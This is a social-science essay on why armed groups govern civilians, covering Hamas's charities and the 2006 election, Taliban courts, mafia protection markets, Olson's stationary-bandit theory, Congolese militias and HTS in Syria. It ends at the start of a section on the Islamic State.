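Hamas's charitable work began more than a decade before the group was founded. In 1973 Ahmed Yassin, a preacher and schoolteacher, founded an Islamic community centre in Gaza called the Mujamma, which offered sports and youth activities. Israel officially recognised it in 1978, hoping that a religious organisation would counterbalance the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), according to *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Szekely, 2015). When the first Palestinian uprising, or intifada, began in December 1987, Yassin and his colleagues feared losing their younger members to more militant groups, so they created Hamas out of the Mujamma and a small security force.

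During the 1990s, Hamas members and sympathisers gained increasing control of the committees that distribute *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires. By 2006 Hamas was providing kindergartens, summer camps, clinics and food aid. Its charities accounted for most of an annual budget of about $70 million, although that figure probably leaves out secret arms shipments.

Hamas boycotted the 1996 election, and until 2000 only 10–15% of Palestinians supported it in polls. Its support rose during the second intifada, which began that year. In the January 2006 parliamentary election, it won 44.5% of the vote and 74 of the 132 seats. Fatah, the nationalist party that had dominated Palestinian politics for decades, won 45 seats.

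Szekely argues that a direct exchange of charity for votes cannot explain this result. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of Palestinians used Hamas's services. A senior Hamas politician, Mahmoud Ramahi, put the share at no more than 20%, and *Crescent and Sword* estimates that about one in six benefited from Islamic charities of all kinds. Even if the share was 20% and every beneficiary who voted chose Hamas, beneficiaries would have supplied less than half of its vote, assuming they turned out at the same rate as everyone else.

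In her view, the charities mattered because they showed what a Hamas government might be like. She compares them to an "architect's scale model" of the state a movement promises to build. Hamas already had a reputation for violence and religious zeal, which attracted fighters but worried many voters. Well-run clinics suggested that its members could also manage a budget honestly. She does not think Hamas planned this effect, since the services came first.

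### Other reasons to vote for Hamas

Since few people used Hamas's charities, most of its votes must have come from people who didn't, but this doesn't show that those voters admired the charities. Many Palestinians wanted to be rid of Fatah. Gallup's *Insights Into Hamas' Victory* (2006) reports a survey that ended a little over two weeks before the election, in which 79% said corruption was widespread in the government and 81% were dissatisfied with its efforts on jobs. In a different poll after the election, 52% of respondents said Fatah had lost because voters wanted to punish it for corruption.

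Szekely replies that angry voters still had to believe that Hamas would be less corrupt, and that the charities made this believable. She points to Islamic Jihad, which was also Islamist and attacked Israel but never drew much support. The comparison helps her case because Islamic Jihad had few charities, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Gallup also found that 67% of Palestinians had confidence in religious organisations and only 37% in the national government. This fits the advertising argument, though people may have been thinking of mosques rather than clinics.

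The electoral system made Hamas's victory look larger than it was. Half the seats went to party lists in proportion to their votes, and Hamas won 29 to Fatah's 28. The other half went to individual candidates in local districts, where Hamas won 45 and Fatah 17. Szekely suggests that voters admired Hamas's candidates more than its programme. But she also acknowledges that Fatah's supporters split their votes, which could produce much the same gap without any special admiration for Hamas's candidates.

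The conflict with Israel is harder to rule out as a reason for Hamas's rise. The Mujamma and its successors had offered services since the 1970s, yet support for Hamas stayed low until the peace process collapsed and the second intifada began. Services alone therefore cannot explain the sudden rise, although they did become more important as the Palestinian Authority, the Fatah-run government, struggled to provide its own. Still, the vote was not a simple endorsement of violence. In Gallup's survey, 54% preferred mostly non-violent resistance and negotiation, and 28% preferred armed struggle. But more people thought suicide bombings had improved the chances of self-determination than thought they had harmed them.

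Some evidence suggests that receiving charity matters more than Szekely allows. *Aid and Radicalization* (Loewenthal, Miaari and Hoeffler, 2021) combines 44 opinion polls from 2004 to 2014 with household surveys about aid. People were more likely to support Hamas in districts where more households received help from religious charities, even though the sums were small. The researchers found no sign that earlier support for Hamas led to more charity later, as it might have if the charities were rewarding loyal districts. They think Hamas works like a club whose benefits tie members to it. However, their data on aid and on political opinions came from different households, so they cannot tell whether the charities won over the people they helped or, as Szekely argues, the neighbours who watched.

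### Judged as a government

Winning office changed what people expected of Hamas. Until 2006, the Palestinian Authority and the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees provided most schools, health care and infrastructure, and Hamas's charities supplemented them. After fighting with Fatah in 2007, Hamas ruled Gaza alone and was accountable for conditions there. Israel and Egypt blockaded the territory, and the United States and the European Union cut off funding to its government. Four years after Hamas took power, its support was higher in the West Bank, where it was out of office, than in Gaza. Szekely attributes Hamas's loss of support in Gaza to its failure to govern as well as it had promised, though she considers much of that failure beyond its control.

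Egypt's Islamists lost their advantage even faster. *Counting Islam* describes how it faded as soon as the Brotherhood and its partners had a record in parliament for voters to judge. In the 2012 presidential election, Islamist candidates were especially vulnerable where voters could learn about their opponents through non-religious networks, even though these voters were just as pious as those who chose Islamists elsewhere.

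The war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 has made the group's standing in Gaza much harder to interpret. Gazans' opinions of Hamas in 2026 reflect the attack, Israel's devastation of the territory and the disputes over diverted aid, as well as how well Hamas once ran its ministries.

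## Justice as the service that matters most: the Taliban's courts

Some scholars think that settling disputes builds authority better than providing welfare does. Their reason is that a patient can use a clinic without accepting that the people who run it have any right to rule, but a person who brings a case to court agrees to let the judge decide it. If both sides then obey the ruling, they have treated the judge as an authority, whatever they think of him privately.

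However, a movement that judges thousands of cases might make as many enemies as friends, because most lawsuits have a loser. Clinics seldom make enemies of their patients. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and regained power in August 2021, are a good test because they judged disputes for years as insurgents and now control all the state's courts.

### A vineyard in Andar

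*Courting Civilians During Conflict* (Grasse, Sexton and Wright, 2024) describes a dispute in Andar, a rural district of Ghazni province, where two families claimed the same vineyard. Both agreed that one family had sold the other a neighbouring plot in the 1950s. The buyers said the sale had included the vineyard, and the sellers denied it. The quarrel had caused a lot of tension in the community by the time one of the claimants went to the local Taliban judge. The judge issued a signed slip ordering everyone involved to come and show their ownership papers. After two days he found for the sellers and barred any further claims by the buyers.

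Taliban judges were often outsiders. The movement recruited them largely from religious schools in Afghanistan and Pakistan that taught Deobandi Islam, a strict Sunni tradition. It rotated them around the country so they had less chance to take bribes or favour local families. The system was well organised by about 2011. Many judges travelled to their cases, as the Maoists' judges did in Nepal. The Taliban left contact details in the villages, and people could summon a judge with a single phone call. The judges applied sharia, or Islamic law, but also took account of local custom.

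The leading study of these courts is a book by the social scientist Adam Baczko. According to Law Gazette's *The Taliban Courts in Afghanistan*, he argues that the courts were cheap to use because they were not corrupt, and that their judges were well trained and independent. The judges belonged to a movement that was fighting a war, so "independent" can only mean independent of the litigants.

The families in Andar could also have gone to a council of elders (a jirga or shura). These councils usually work by word of mouth, whereas the Taliban courts were "organised and documented", as the Afghan lawyer Murtaza Haqiqat says in The National's *Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice*. The elders also had no means of enforcing a decision. In Ghaziabad district, two families fighting over a forest went to arbitration, but the loser ignored the result and went unpunished. Taliban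 judges later decided the case and threatened arson if either family broke the judgment.

Western governments put millions into local councils after losing hope of reforming the state's courts. Baczko thinks the money achieved little. There were so many councils that a person who disliked one decision could go to another, according to Afghan Eye's *How the Taliban Won?* (2023). A Taliban ruling was worth more to the winner because it was much harder for the loser to escape.

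### The state's courts

Government courts charged fees, and many villagers had to travel a long way to reach them. The courts' procedures came largely from Western models that few villagers knew. The courts also had a long backlog of property disputes, some dating from the Soviet war of the 1980s.

Bribery made matters worse. In a public debate in Zabul province, civil society activist Abdul Razaq Qaisarkhel said people resented judges and prosecutors for taking bribes, so they went to the Taliban instead. IWPR's *Afghans Turn to Taleban Justice* reports similar complaints from debates in two other provinces.

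Some senior Americans came to the same conclusion. John Sopko, who oversaw US reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, told Congress in 2020 that three Afghans he worked with had advised their families to use Taliban courts. General Stanley McChrystal, who had commanded the international forces there, conceded that effective courts were making the Taliban more popular even among people who did not entirely support them.

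Still, many Afghans were willing to use the state's courts. A quarterly household survey funded by NATO asked people where they would take a dispute. Between 2008 and 2013, about 46% of respondents in the average district chose a government court. The others did not all prefer the Taliban, since they could also choose a council of elders.

### What changed when a court arrived

Grasse and colleagues used this survey to estimate how Taliban courts affected opinion. Antonio Giustozzi, a historian of the Taliban, gave them field reports on where the courts operated from 2011 to 2013. Researchers had compiled these reports using information from Taliban officials and local elders.

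The Taliban chose where to send judges, so a simple comparison of districts with and without courts would mislead. Grasse and colleagues therefore used a method called trajectory balancing. They weighted the districts without courts so that their average followed the same path as that of the court districts in the years before the courts arrived. They used this weighted average to estimate what would have happened in the court districts if the courts had never arrived.

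The table gives their main estimates. The averages in the last four rows are for districts without courts.

| Outcome, by district and year | Average | Estimated effect of a court |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a dispute to a state court | 46% | −7 points |
| Say the Taliban's return would be good for the country | 21% | +5 points |
| Say the government has more local influence than its opponents | 71% | −7 points |
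| Chance of any violent dispute between civilians | 47% | −9 points |
| Chance of any violent dispute over property | 15% | −6 points |
| Chance that insurgents intimidate civilians | 25% | +15 points |
| Number of incidents involving improvised bombs | 11.6 | +7.8 |

The drop in violent disputes suggests that the courts settled quarrels. If the drop had appeared only because people in Taliban areas stopped reporting violence, reports of ordinary crime should have fallen too, but they did not.

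Intimidation, which here includes the killing of suspected informers, became more common at the same time. Grasse and colleagues think the courts made it easier. If insurgents kill suspects more or less at random, a villager gains little by refusing to inform, because they may kill him anyway. A trial gives him some chance of proving his innocence, which makes it safer to stay away from the government and lets the insurgents punish informers with less risk of a backlash. The courts also relied on villagers for facts about cases, and those villagers could report their neighbours' contacts with the government too. Baczko and Giustozzi found that a judge might turn up uninvited to ask about a dispute, presumably because Taliban intelligence had heard of it.

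This makes the survey answers harder to trust, because frightened people may praise the Taliban. Grasse and colleagues found no rise in refusals to answer, and the results were the same among respondents who said they felt very comfortable during the interview. Both checks help, but a frightened person might also claim to be comfortable.

The method also cannot account for the Taliban's plans, because it matches districts on their past. In a 2018 paper published by ODI, a British think tank, Ashley Jackson drew on interviews across Afghanistan and found that Taliban governance usually came before the capture of territory and prepared the way for it. If commanders sent judges to places they were already planning to attack, some of the extra bombs would have gone off without the courts. The results hold up when Grasse and colleagues adjust for earlier Taliban influence, but that does not fully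 answer the objection.

### Winners, losers and neighbours

The courts seem to have made fewer enemies than one might expect. One man who lost his case told Baczko he was not upset with the judges, because they followed sharia and "I cannot oppose the Sharia". The Taliban benefited from his respect for the law because they were the ones who applied it.

Winners had a more practical reason to support the Taliban. Giustozzi observed that if the government returned to an area, people who had lost cases could ask it for help against those who had won. The family that kept the vineyard in Andar therefore had a reason to want the Taliban to stay. So did many neighbours, who wanted the quarrels to remain settled. In Ghaziabad, even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved of the ruling on the forest. Baczko argues that each verdict made the peace the insurgents had created more dependent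 on their presence.

This kind of dependence is harder for a government to break than dependence on a hospital. Egypt's government could seize the Brotherhood's hospitals and keep them open under new managers. But if the Afghan government had promised to uphold the Taliban's rulings, few people would have believed it, because the rulings came from its enemy.

Baczko gives more credit to the quality of the courts. According to a George Washington University notice for one of his talks, he argues that due process, impartial judges and reliable enforcement made them one of the few predictable institutions in rural life. But people can value a predictable court without wanting the group behind it to run the country. Grasse and colleagues estimate that a court would raise the share of people who welcomed a Taliban return from about 21% to 26% in an average district.

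People's freedom to choose a court also shrank over time. Jackson and Florian Weigand interviewed dozens of Taliban members and court users in the west and north-west for *Rebel rule of law* (2020). They conclude that the Taliban used their courts to compel civilians to follow their rules, and to weaken and replace both elders' councils and state courts. Where the Taliban had replaced these, a villager with a dispute may have had no other court or council to take it to.

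### The victory of 2021

The United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw its troops. In August 2021, as the withdrawal neared its end, the Afghan army collapsed and President Ashraf Ghani fled Kabul. The Taliban's courts cannot explain the timing of the collapse, because they had been operating widely for a decade. Rebel courts are also too common to guarantee victory. Rebels offered some form of law or courts in slightly over half of the civil wars between 1945 and 2012, and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg found no correlation between having them and winning.

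The courts may still have helped the Taliban fight. Haqiqat believed they helped with recruitment. Recruitment is hard to observe, but Grasse and colleagues found no consistent change in the records, and they think information mattered more. In a sample of more than 62,000 Afghans, people who would use a government court were more willing to tell the security forces about a planted bomb. However, the survey only began asking this after many Taliban courts had opened, so it cannot show that the courts made people less willing to report bombs.

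The courts may also have made people less inclined to resist the Taliban's takeover. The Diplomat's *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (2024) cites survey experiments from late 2020 in which more than 60% of Afghans supported peace and were indifferent to the Taliban being in control. It argues that Afghans gambled on peace with the Taliban partly because they had seen its courts work. This indifference would have helped the Taliban, since people who do not mind who wins are unlikely to risk their lives for a failing government. But decades of war could have produced the same indifference in people with no experience of the Taliban's courts.

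### The only state courts

After taking power, the Taliban removed all the former government's judges and appointed men affiliated with the movement, most of them ethnic Pashtuns. They recalled only a handful of the old judges, according to *Former judges and prosecutors*, a 2026 report from the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). Elsewhere, the EUAA notes that the Taliban also abolished the 2004 constitution and began reviewing older laws for compliance with sharia, but have not announced which remain in force.

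The Taliban's courts handled 70,376 cases in the first months of 2026, including 2,929 before the Supreme Court's own divisions, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Afghan courts handled over 70,000 cases in 3 months* (2026). The Supreme Court supplied these figures and presents them as evidence of its efforts to ensure justice. They are poor evidence of public trust, because litigants can no longer choose a rival state court. People also often settle legal disputes informally, both because they prefer to and because judges refer cases to informal bodies, according to a UN finding cited by the EUAA.

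The Taliban now also have a stake in some land cases. In October 2025 a special court ruled that all 5,640 acres of a housing development in Nangarhar province belonged to the state. The justice ministry told residents to seek compensation from the private sellers of their plots, according to Afghanistan International's *Taliban Extend Land Seizures, Taking Over Influential Afghan Leader Township* (2025). The ruling may have been correct, since the ministry said the court had reviewed the documents thoroughly. But the court awarded the land to the government that appointed it, so it was not neutral in the way a judge can be when deciding between two families.

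On 4 January 2026 the Taliban issued a criminal procedure code of 119 articles without announcing it to the public. It became known after an Afghan human rights organisation obtained a copy (Rawadari, *Press Release Regarding the Implications of the "Criminal Procedure Code for Courts"*, 2026). The code divides society into four classes and gives clerics near-immunity, according to Pandey's *Taliban’s New Criminal Code Legalises Slavery, Enforces Class-Based Justice In Afghanistan* (2026). It also widens judges' discretion and ties sentences to social status, as Faiz explains in *Taliban’s new criminal procedure code introduces class-based justice and slavery terminology*. If judges apply the code as written, they will be less impartial and less predictable, and Baczko thought impartiality and predictability had drawn people to the wartime courts.

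Women fare especially badly. The Taliban have barred them from working as judges, prosecutors or lawyers in the courts. Under the new code, a husband who beats his wife with a stick faces punishment only if she can prove that he seriously injured her. A woman who leaves home without permission commits a crime, and so do relatives who shelter her, according to *The Taliban’s New “Criminal Procedure Code for Courts”*, a legal commentary.

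Both male and female defendants have little legal help. The Taliban have marginalised defence lawyers, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network. Afghanistan International reported that in May 2026 a Taliban official told applicants for a lawyer's licence that the districts had too few defence lawyers, but also urged them to "appropriately represent" the Taliban system.

Competition may have kept the wartime judges careful, since a villager who thought a ruling unfair could complain to the government or tell its soldiers where the insurgents were. That pressure has largely gone. The UK Home Office's *Fear of the Taliban* cites a December 2025 report by UN sanctions monitors that the Taliban "do not recognize the need for popular support or consent". It is also dangerous for Afghans to complain about an unfair ruling because, according to an analyst quoted in EUAA's *Afghanistan COI Report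 Country Focus* (2026), the Taliban have informants in mosques and among neighbours.

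## The view that protection is a business: mafias and bandits who settle

Economists who study armed rule usually start with what the group earns, whereas explanations based on welfare or justice depend on what civilians think of it. They argue that an armed group sells protection, or forces people to buy it, because it is profitable. The group pays for patrols and courts only as far as they bring in more than they cost. Civilians may come to approve of the group, but in this theory they pay because refusing would leave them worse off. The profit doesn't have to come from the people who get the services. In *Gang Rule* (2021), by Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, gang leaders in Medellín said they governed partly to protect their drug sales.

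Mafias and settled bandits both treat protection as a business, but they make money differently. A mafioso sells protection to chosen customers and profits when people cannot trust one another. A settled bandit taxes everyone in a territory and profits when they produce more, so ordinary people can hope for more from him than from a mafioso.

### Selling trust

The best-known account of mafias as businesses is sociologist Diego Gambetta's *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), which describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection.

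The demand for protection came from distrust. Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, argues that Sicilians under Spanish rule could rely on neither the fairness nor the protection of the law. When nobody reliably punished cheats, people became wary of dealing with strangers, and trade suffered. Distrust led to organised crime where an ambitious man could also rise, such as in large cities, on estates with absent owners and in areas of thriving small farms. In very poor villages with no prospect of getting ahead, people mostly kept to themselves.

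Gambetta's main example of a guaranteed deal comes from Naples in 1863. A coachman had just bought a horse that slipped on slopes, took fright at bells and had crashed into a flock of sheep. A member of the Camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the mafia, used to protect him. This man, whom the coachman called "a great gentleman", had controlled the horse market, checked the sales and taken a tip from both buyer and seller. He was now in jail, so the coachman had bought the horse without him.

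The camorrista solved a real problem. A seller knows far more than a buyer about a horse's faults, so a wary buyer will offer little or walk away even if the horse is sound, and an honest seller loses the sale. If both men believe that the camorrista will punish a cheat, the buyer can safely pay a good price, and both have a reason to tip the camorrista. A livestock seller quoted in La Sorte's *Protection* (2014) describes a similar arrangement with a butcher. Each expects the other to cheat him, so they pay a percentage to a third man, "Peppe", to make them agree.

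Gambetta suggests that the seller's tip may also have paid the camorrista to send customers to one seller rather than another, a service less useful to the public. The camorrista had reasons not to guarantee every seller in the market. He could not have checked every sale, and some sellers would have benefited from the market's good name without paying him. If every deal went well, buyers might also have concluded that the sellers were honest and a guarantor was no longer needed.

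A year earlier, the same camorrista had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a good one. The victim may just have been a passing buyer who was not worth protecting. Gambetta also considers the possibility that the sale reminded everybody what happened to people who bought without protection. A guarantor benefits from what Gambetta calls "regulated injections of distrust", because he would have nothing to sell if buyers and sellers trusted each other.

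This makes a mafia a poor substitute for a state. In a passage from his book quoted by Mises Daily, Gambetta writes that the mafia has "not citizens but at best clients" and that the price of protection varies with the customer's wealth and the seller's whims.

### Protection or extortion

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, distinguishes protection from extortion by asking who produces the danger. A racketeer creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. Someone who shields people from a danger he has little control over is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors.

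By this test, the camorrista gave the coachman real protection, because dishonest horse dealers would have cheated him anyway. If the camorrista had sent dealers to cheat people who refused to pay, he would have been a racketeer. Most cases are harder to judge because one payment can buy both real protection and safety from the protector himself. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who studied Sicily in the 1870s, thought nobody could separate the two, because a man who paid off criminals avoided their hostility but also gained their friendship and its advantages. Gambetta's list of these advantages includes help against competitors, isolated bandits and cheats. Customers' opinions don't settle the matter either, because people who value the protection may still be unable to refuse it safely.

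Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, applied the same test to governments. He argued that many of them exaggerate or provoke the foreign threats they claim to protect people from, and to that extent they run protection rackets too.

### Where the Sicilian mafia arose

If mafias sell protection, they should appear where people own something valuable and the state does not guard it. Economists have tested this prediction on nineteenth-century Sicily.

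Until Sicily officially abolished feudalism in 1812, barons kept private armies to guard their fields. Later reforms broke up many estates, and by one estimate the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The new owners generally lived in cities, far from their cattle, and the whole island usually had fewer than 350 rural policemen, many of them former bandits. The barons' former guards had the skills to protect the new owners' property.

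*Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Bandiera, 2002) argues that dividing the land made protection more profitable. Thieves who find one farm guarded move on to the next, so each owner who pays for protection makes it more valuable to his neighbours. With more owners, the mafia can make them compete for protection and charge more, even if the amount of land and cattle stays the same. In Bandiera's model, the mafia never protects everybody, however cheap protection is to provide, because an owner will pay more if his neighbours remain exposed.

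In the model, each landowner does better by paying, whatever the others do, but all would have been better off if nobody had paid. This can be true even if the mafia did not send the thieves, so a mafia could pass Tilly's test as a legitimate protector and still leave its customers worse off as a group.

To test the theory, Bandiera coded data on 70 towns from an 1881 parliamentary survey. Where land was more divided, the mafia was more likely to be active, and its activity was more intense. She acknowledges that the data did not allow a rigorous test. Towns with many small properties may also have differed from the others in other ways, including the crops they grew.

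*Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, 2017) argues that citrus fruit mattered more. Demand for oranges and lemons surged in the late eighteenth century after James Lind discovered that citrus fruit cured scurvy. According to a University of Manchester summary, the paper's data come from a parliamentary inquiry into agriculture between 1881 and 1886, and the mafia's growth was strongly associated with the surge in demand for lemons. Citrus growing is a more reliable predictor of where the mafia was active than the division of land. There is also some evidence that the mafia was associated with large plantations, which doesn't fit the land-reform explanation well.

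The demand for lemons came from outside Sicily, so the mafia cannot have caused it. But farmers chose where to plant the trees, and the best places for lemons may have attracted criminals for other reasons. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, largely avoid this problem by studying sulphur, another valuable Sicilian export, because geology determines where it lies. They found that the mafia was more widespread in municipalities with sulphur deposits than in those without.

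The three explanations are compatible, since cattle, lemons and sulphur all gave thieves something to steal. But a rich town attracts extortion as well as creating demand for protection, so in all three cases, finding the mafia near wealth does not show whether it was protecting people or extorting them. The land and lemon studies also rely on parliamentary inquiries of the 1880s, whose informants may have mistaken ordinary banditry for mafia activity or kept quiet about the mafia.

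Evidence from Japan bears more directly on whether gangsters provide a service. Bandiera cites research by Milhaupt and West, who found that over a 25-year period, the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups, had fewer members when people filed more civil cases in district courts. One would expect this if the yakuza settled disputes that the courts did not.

### From roving to stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson was puzzled by the popularity of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord in the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects but also used his army to suppress bandits, including a large roving force led by a man called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson explains why people might prefer a thief who stays and taxes them to one who robs them and moves on.

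A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to somebody else. Farmers who expect this have little reason to plant or save, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit strong enough to keep rivals out can do better by settling down. If he takes a regular share and lets people keep the rest, they will produce more. He also gains from stopping murder and theft among his subjects, since both reduce what he can tax. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

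An example with invented numbers shows how far this self-interest goes. Suppose that a territory's potential output, R, depends on how much the ruler spends on order, G:

R = 40√G

Without order, people produce nothing, and each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. Taxes also discourage work, so at a tax rate t people actually produce only (1 − t)R. The ruler collects a share t of that, and his profit is:

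t(1 − t)R − G

He gets the most revenue when t is 50%, because t(1 − t) peaks there at a quarter. At a higher rate, people would work so much less that he would collect less in total. At 50%, his revenue is 10√G. An extra unit of spending on order brings him 5/√G, so he increases spending until that return falls to 1, when G is 25. Output is then 100. He collects 50, spends 25 on order and keeps 25.

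A planner who wanted the most for everyone, and who could fund order without discouraging work, would spend 400 on order, the amount that maximises 40√G − G.

Now suppose the ruler must pay for order today but has only a 50% chance of still holding the territory when the returns arrive. His expected revenue halves to 5√G, and he spends just 6.25.

| | Planner | Secure ruler | Ruler with a 50% chance of staying |
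|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on order | 400 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Output | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| Left to the people | 400 | 50 | 25, if whoever holds the place taxes at 50% |

The secure ruler is much better for his subjects than anarchy, under which this territory would produce nothing, but he still provides far less order than they would want. He gets only half of any extra output, so he stops spending on order when another unit of spending would add less than two units of output. The planner continues until it would add less than one. The insecure ruler cuts spending on order by three-quarters, and output falls by half.

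*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), a formal version of the theory, proves that a majority earning its own income takes less from the rest of society than an autocrat would. Olson explains that high taxes would reduce the majority's earnings as well as its tax receipts.

A ruler who expects to leave soon also has a reason to seize property outright. An ox might take ten years to yield its own value in taxes, so a bandit who expects to lose the village next month gains by taking the ox. He may promise not to, but no court can hold him to it. Olson thinks this often gave subjects good reason to mean it when they shouted "long live the king."

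Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats rulers as profit maximisers, citing Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson acknowledges that autocrats spend heavily on military power and prestige. That explains how they use the surplus, but not why a secure ruler would ruin the people who produce it. The objection matters for armed groups because many also fight for a cause, and some would accept a poorer territory to remake it.

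### War and taxes in Europe

Tilly also rejects the idea that governments began as agreements among the people they ruled, but he gives war a larger part than Olson does. European rulers fought to defeat or hold off their rivals. Wars were expensive, so rulers taxed their subjects, borrowed from people with capital and came to have an interest in helping those people prosper. They did not set out to create national states, and popular resistance forced them to concede protection and limits on their own power.

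Tilly uses the economic historian Frederic Lane's arithmetic to explain who gains from protection. If protection costs a prince 50 to provide and he collects 75 in taxes, he keeps 25, which Lane calls tribute. If a merchant pays this prince 10 for access to markets and foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access, the merchant has an advantage of 5, so he has a good reason to support the prince even if he feels no loyalty to him.

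Tilly says his essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", although it grew out of his historical research on France and other European states. It is useful mainly as a source of ideas to test.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups have repeatedly set up and abandoned small governments since the 1990s. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used changes in mineral prices to study when and where they do this. His surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, interviewed randomly chosen households in private and compared the answers with a history that local experts had compiled.

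The region's two main minerals differ in how easily miners can hide them. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. Porters carry it from the mine in bags of up to 75 kg, and planes then fly it out. A gold miner typically finds between 0.1 and 10 grams a day, and many miners swallow their gold to hide it from anyone who might tax it.

In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 set off a speculative rush for coltan. The daily price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Armed groups fought over the mines, and the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points. But the winners often stayed and provided security at the mines. They blocked the roads out, inspected the porters' loads and took a proportion as customs duty. These changes were concentrated near airstrips, where traders could ship the coltan out.

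The price of gold rose after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012. Armed groups could not tax the gold itself, so they charged miners for permission to work. They also settled in villages that were, on average, a ten-hour walk from the mine, where the miners' families lived and spent the miners' earnings. There they taxed food markets and became more likely to set up a tax administration.

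In nearby villages, however, the rise in the coltan price led groups that could tax coltan at the mine to dismantle their tax and justice administrations. This is hard to explain if armed groups govern mainly to win loyalty, since the villagers' loyalty was no less useful than before. It makes sense if administration is an expense that a group drops when it finds easier money.

These results are more convincing than a comparison of rich and poor villages would be, because Congo produces too little gold to affect the world price, and speculation abroad drove the rise in coltan prices. The effects were moderate. A doubling of the US coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and security at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and a doubling of the gold price raised a similar index in gold villages by 0.33.

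Some groups built elaborate governments. In September 2017, one of them, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It punished theft and sexual offences, counted the population for its poll tax, and set its business tax to compete with the Congolese state's rate. It also had a logo and an anthem.

Sánchez de la Sierra then asked whether villagers gained from having a stationary bandit. He measured welfare by cattle purchases, the number of people moving in, and weddings, which are expensive in the region. Villages did better under a militia than with no stationary bandit, and they also did better under Congolese army units, whose members ran their own illegal protection rackets. Groups that represented foreign ethnic interests brought no clear benefit.

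Armed groups might have chosen villages that were already becoming richer. To address this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement under which many groups withdrew, and compared the villages they left with villages that had no stationary bandit in 2002. Having a militia raised the welfare index by 0.71 standard deviations, while the main foreign-backed group again made no clear difference. This does not fit the simplest version of Olson's theory, in which any secure bandit has the same reason to protect his subjects. Sánchez de la Sierra's own model allows some groups to care about the population as well as revenue.

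Prosperity and legitimacy did not go together. Households considered village militias legitimate in 75% of the periods when one controlled their village, and army units in 69%, but regional militias, which had grown beyond their home villages, in only 20%. Yet regional militias account for the welfare gains attributed to militias in general, so many people seem to have lived better under a ruler whose right to rule they rejected. These judgments are recollections, and people may judge a group more harshly once it has gone, but that would not explain why they judged village militias so much more kindly.

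Later research in the same region tested Olson's claim about time horizons. By 2009, armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting remote villages. An international military operation then permanently ended their ability to tax some of them. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues found that the same groups began violently seizing the villagers' property. The groups had lost the future income that had made restraint worthwhile. Another version of the paper, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, reports no such effect where the state negotiated with the rebels, although negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy.

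### From Idlib to Damascus

In Olson's theory, a successful bandit eventually becomes a government. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group descended from al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, became Syria's government in December 2024. It had previously controlled much of Idlib province in north-western Syria, where a civilian administration, the Salvation Government, had operated under its protection since 2017. HTS drew income from the fuel trade and from a border crossing with Turkey, where lorries, like sacks of coltan, were hard to hide and therefore easier to tax. A ceasefire between Turkey and Russia in March 2020 largely froze the front line, so the group had more reason to expect to keep its territory.

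Many residents disliked the terms of HTS's rule. In 2024 crowds in Idlib protested against torture in its prisons and called for its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, to step down. That November HTS led an offensive against Bashar al-Assad's government, and on 8 December the rebels took Damascus. Al-Sharaa became interim president in January 2025, and the new authorities announced that HTS and other armed factions would dissolve.

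The new government soon failed to protect some of its subjects. In March 2025, after attacks by Assad loyalists, fighters aligned with the government killed hundreds of civilians from the Alawite minority on the coast. More sectarian killings followed in the southern province of Sweida in July. Olson's ruler has a strong interest in preventing such massacres and the monopoly of force needed to prevent them. But al-Sharaa had inherited a country full of armed factions, and he did not fully control even those on his own side.

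Foreign governments still accepted him. The United States ended most of its sanctions on Syria during 2025, and al-Sharaa visited the White House that November. Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, argues that legitimacy depends less on the consent of the governed than on whether other power-holders back a ruler's decisions. By that definition, al-Sharaa gained much legitimacy in his first year, regardless of whether Alawites on the coast accepted his right to rule them.

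## How insurgents tax: the Islamic State, the FARC and al-Shabaab

Taxes are a good test of the view that armed rule is a business. To tax people, a group has to find out what they own or carry, reach them to collect, and decide what to give them in return, if anything. If the business view is right, the group will tax wealth that is hard to hide, keep its demands steady where it expects to stay, and spend on keeping order only where that brings in more money than it costs.

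### The Islamic State

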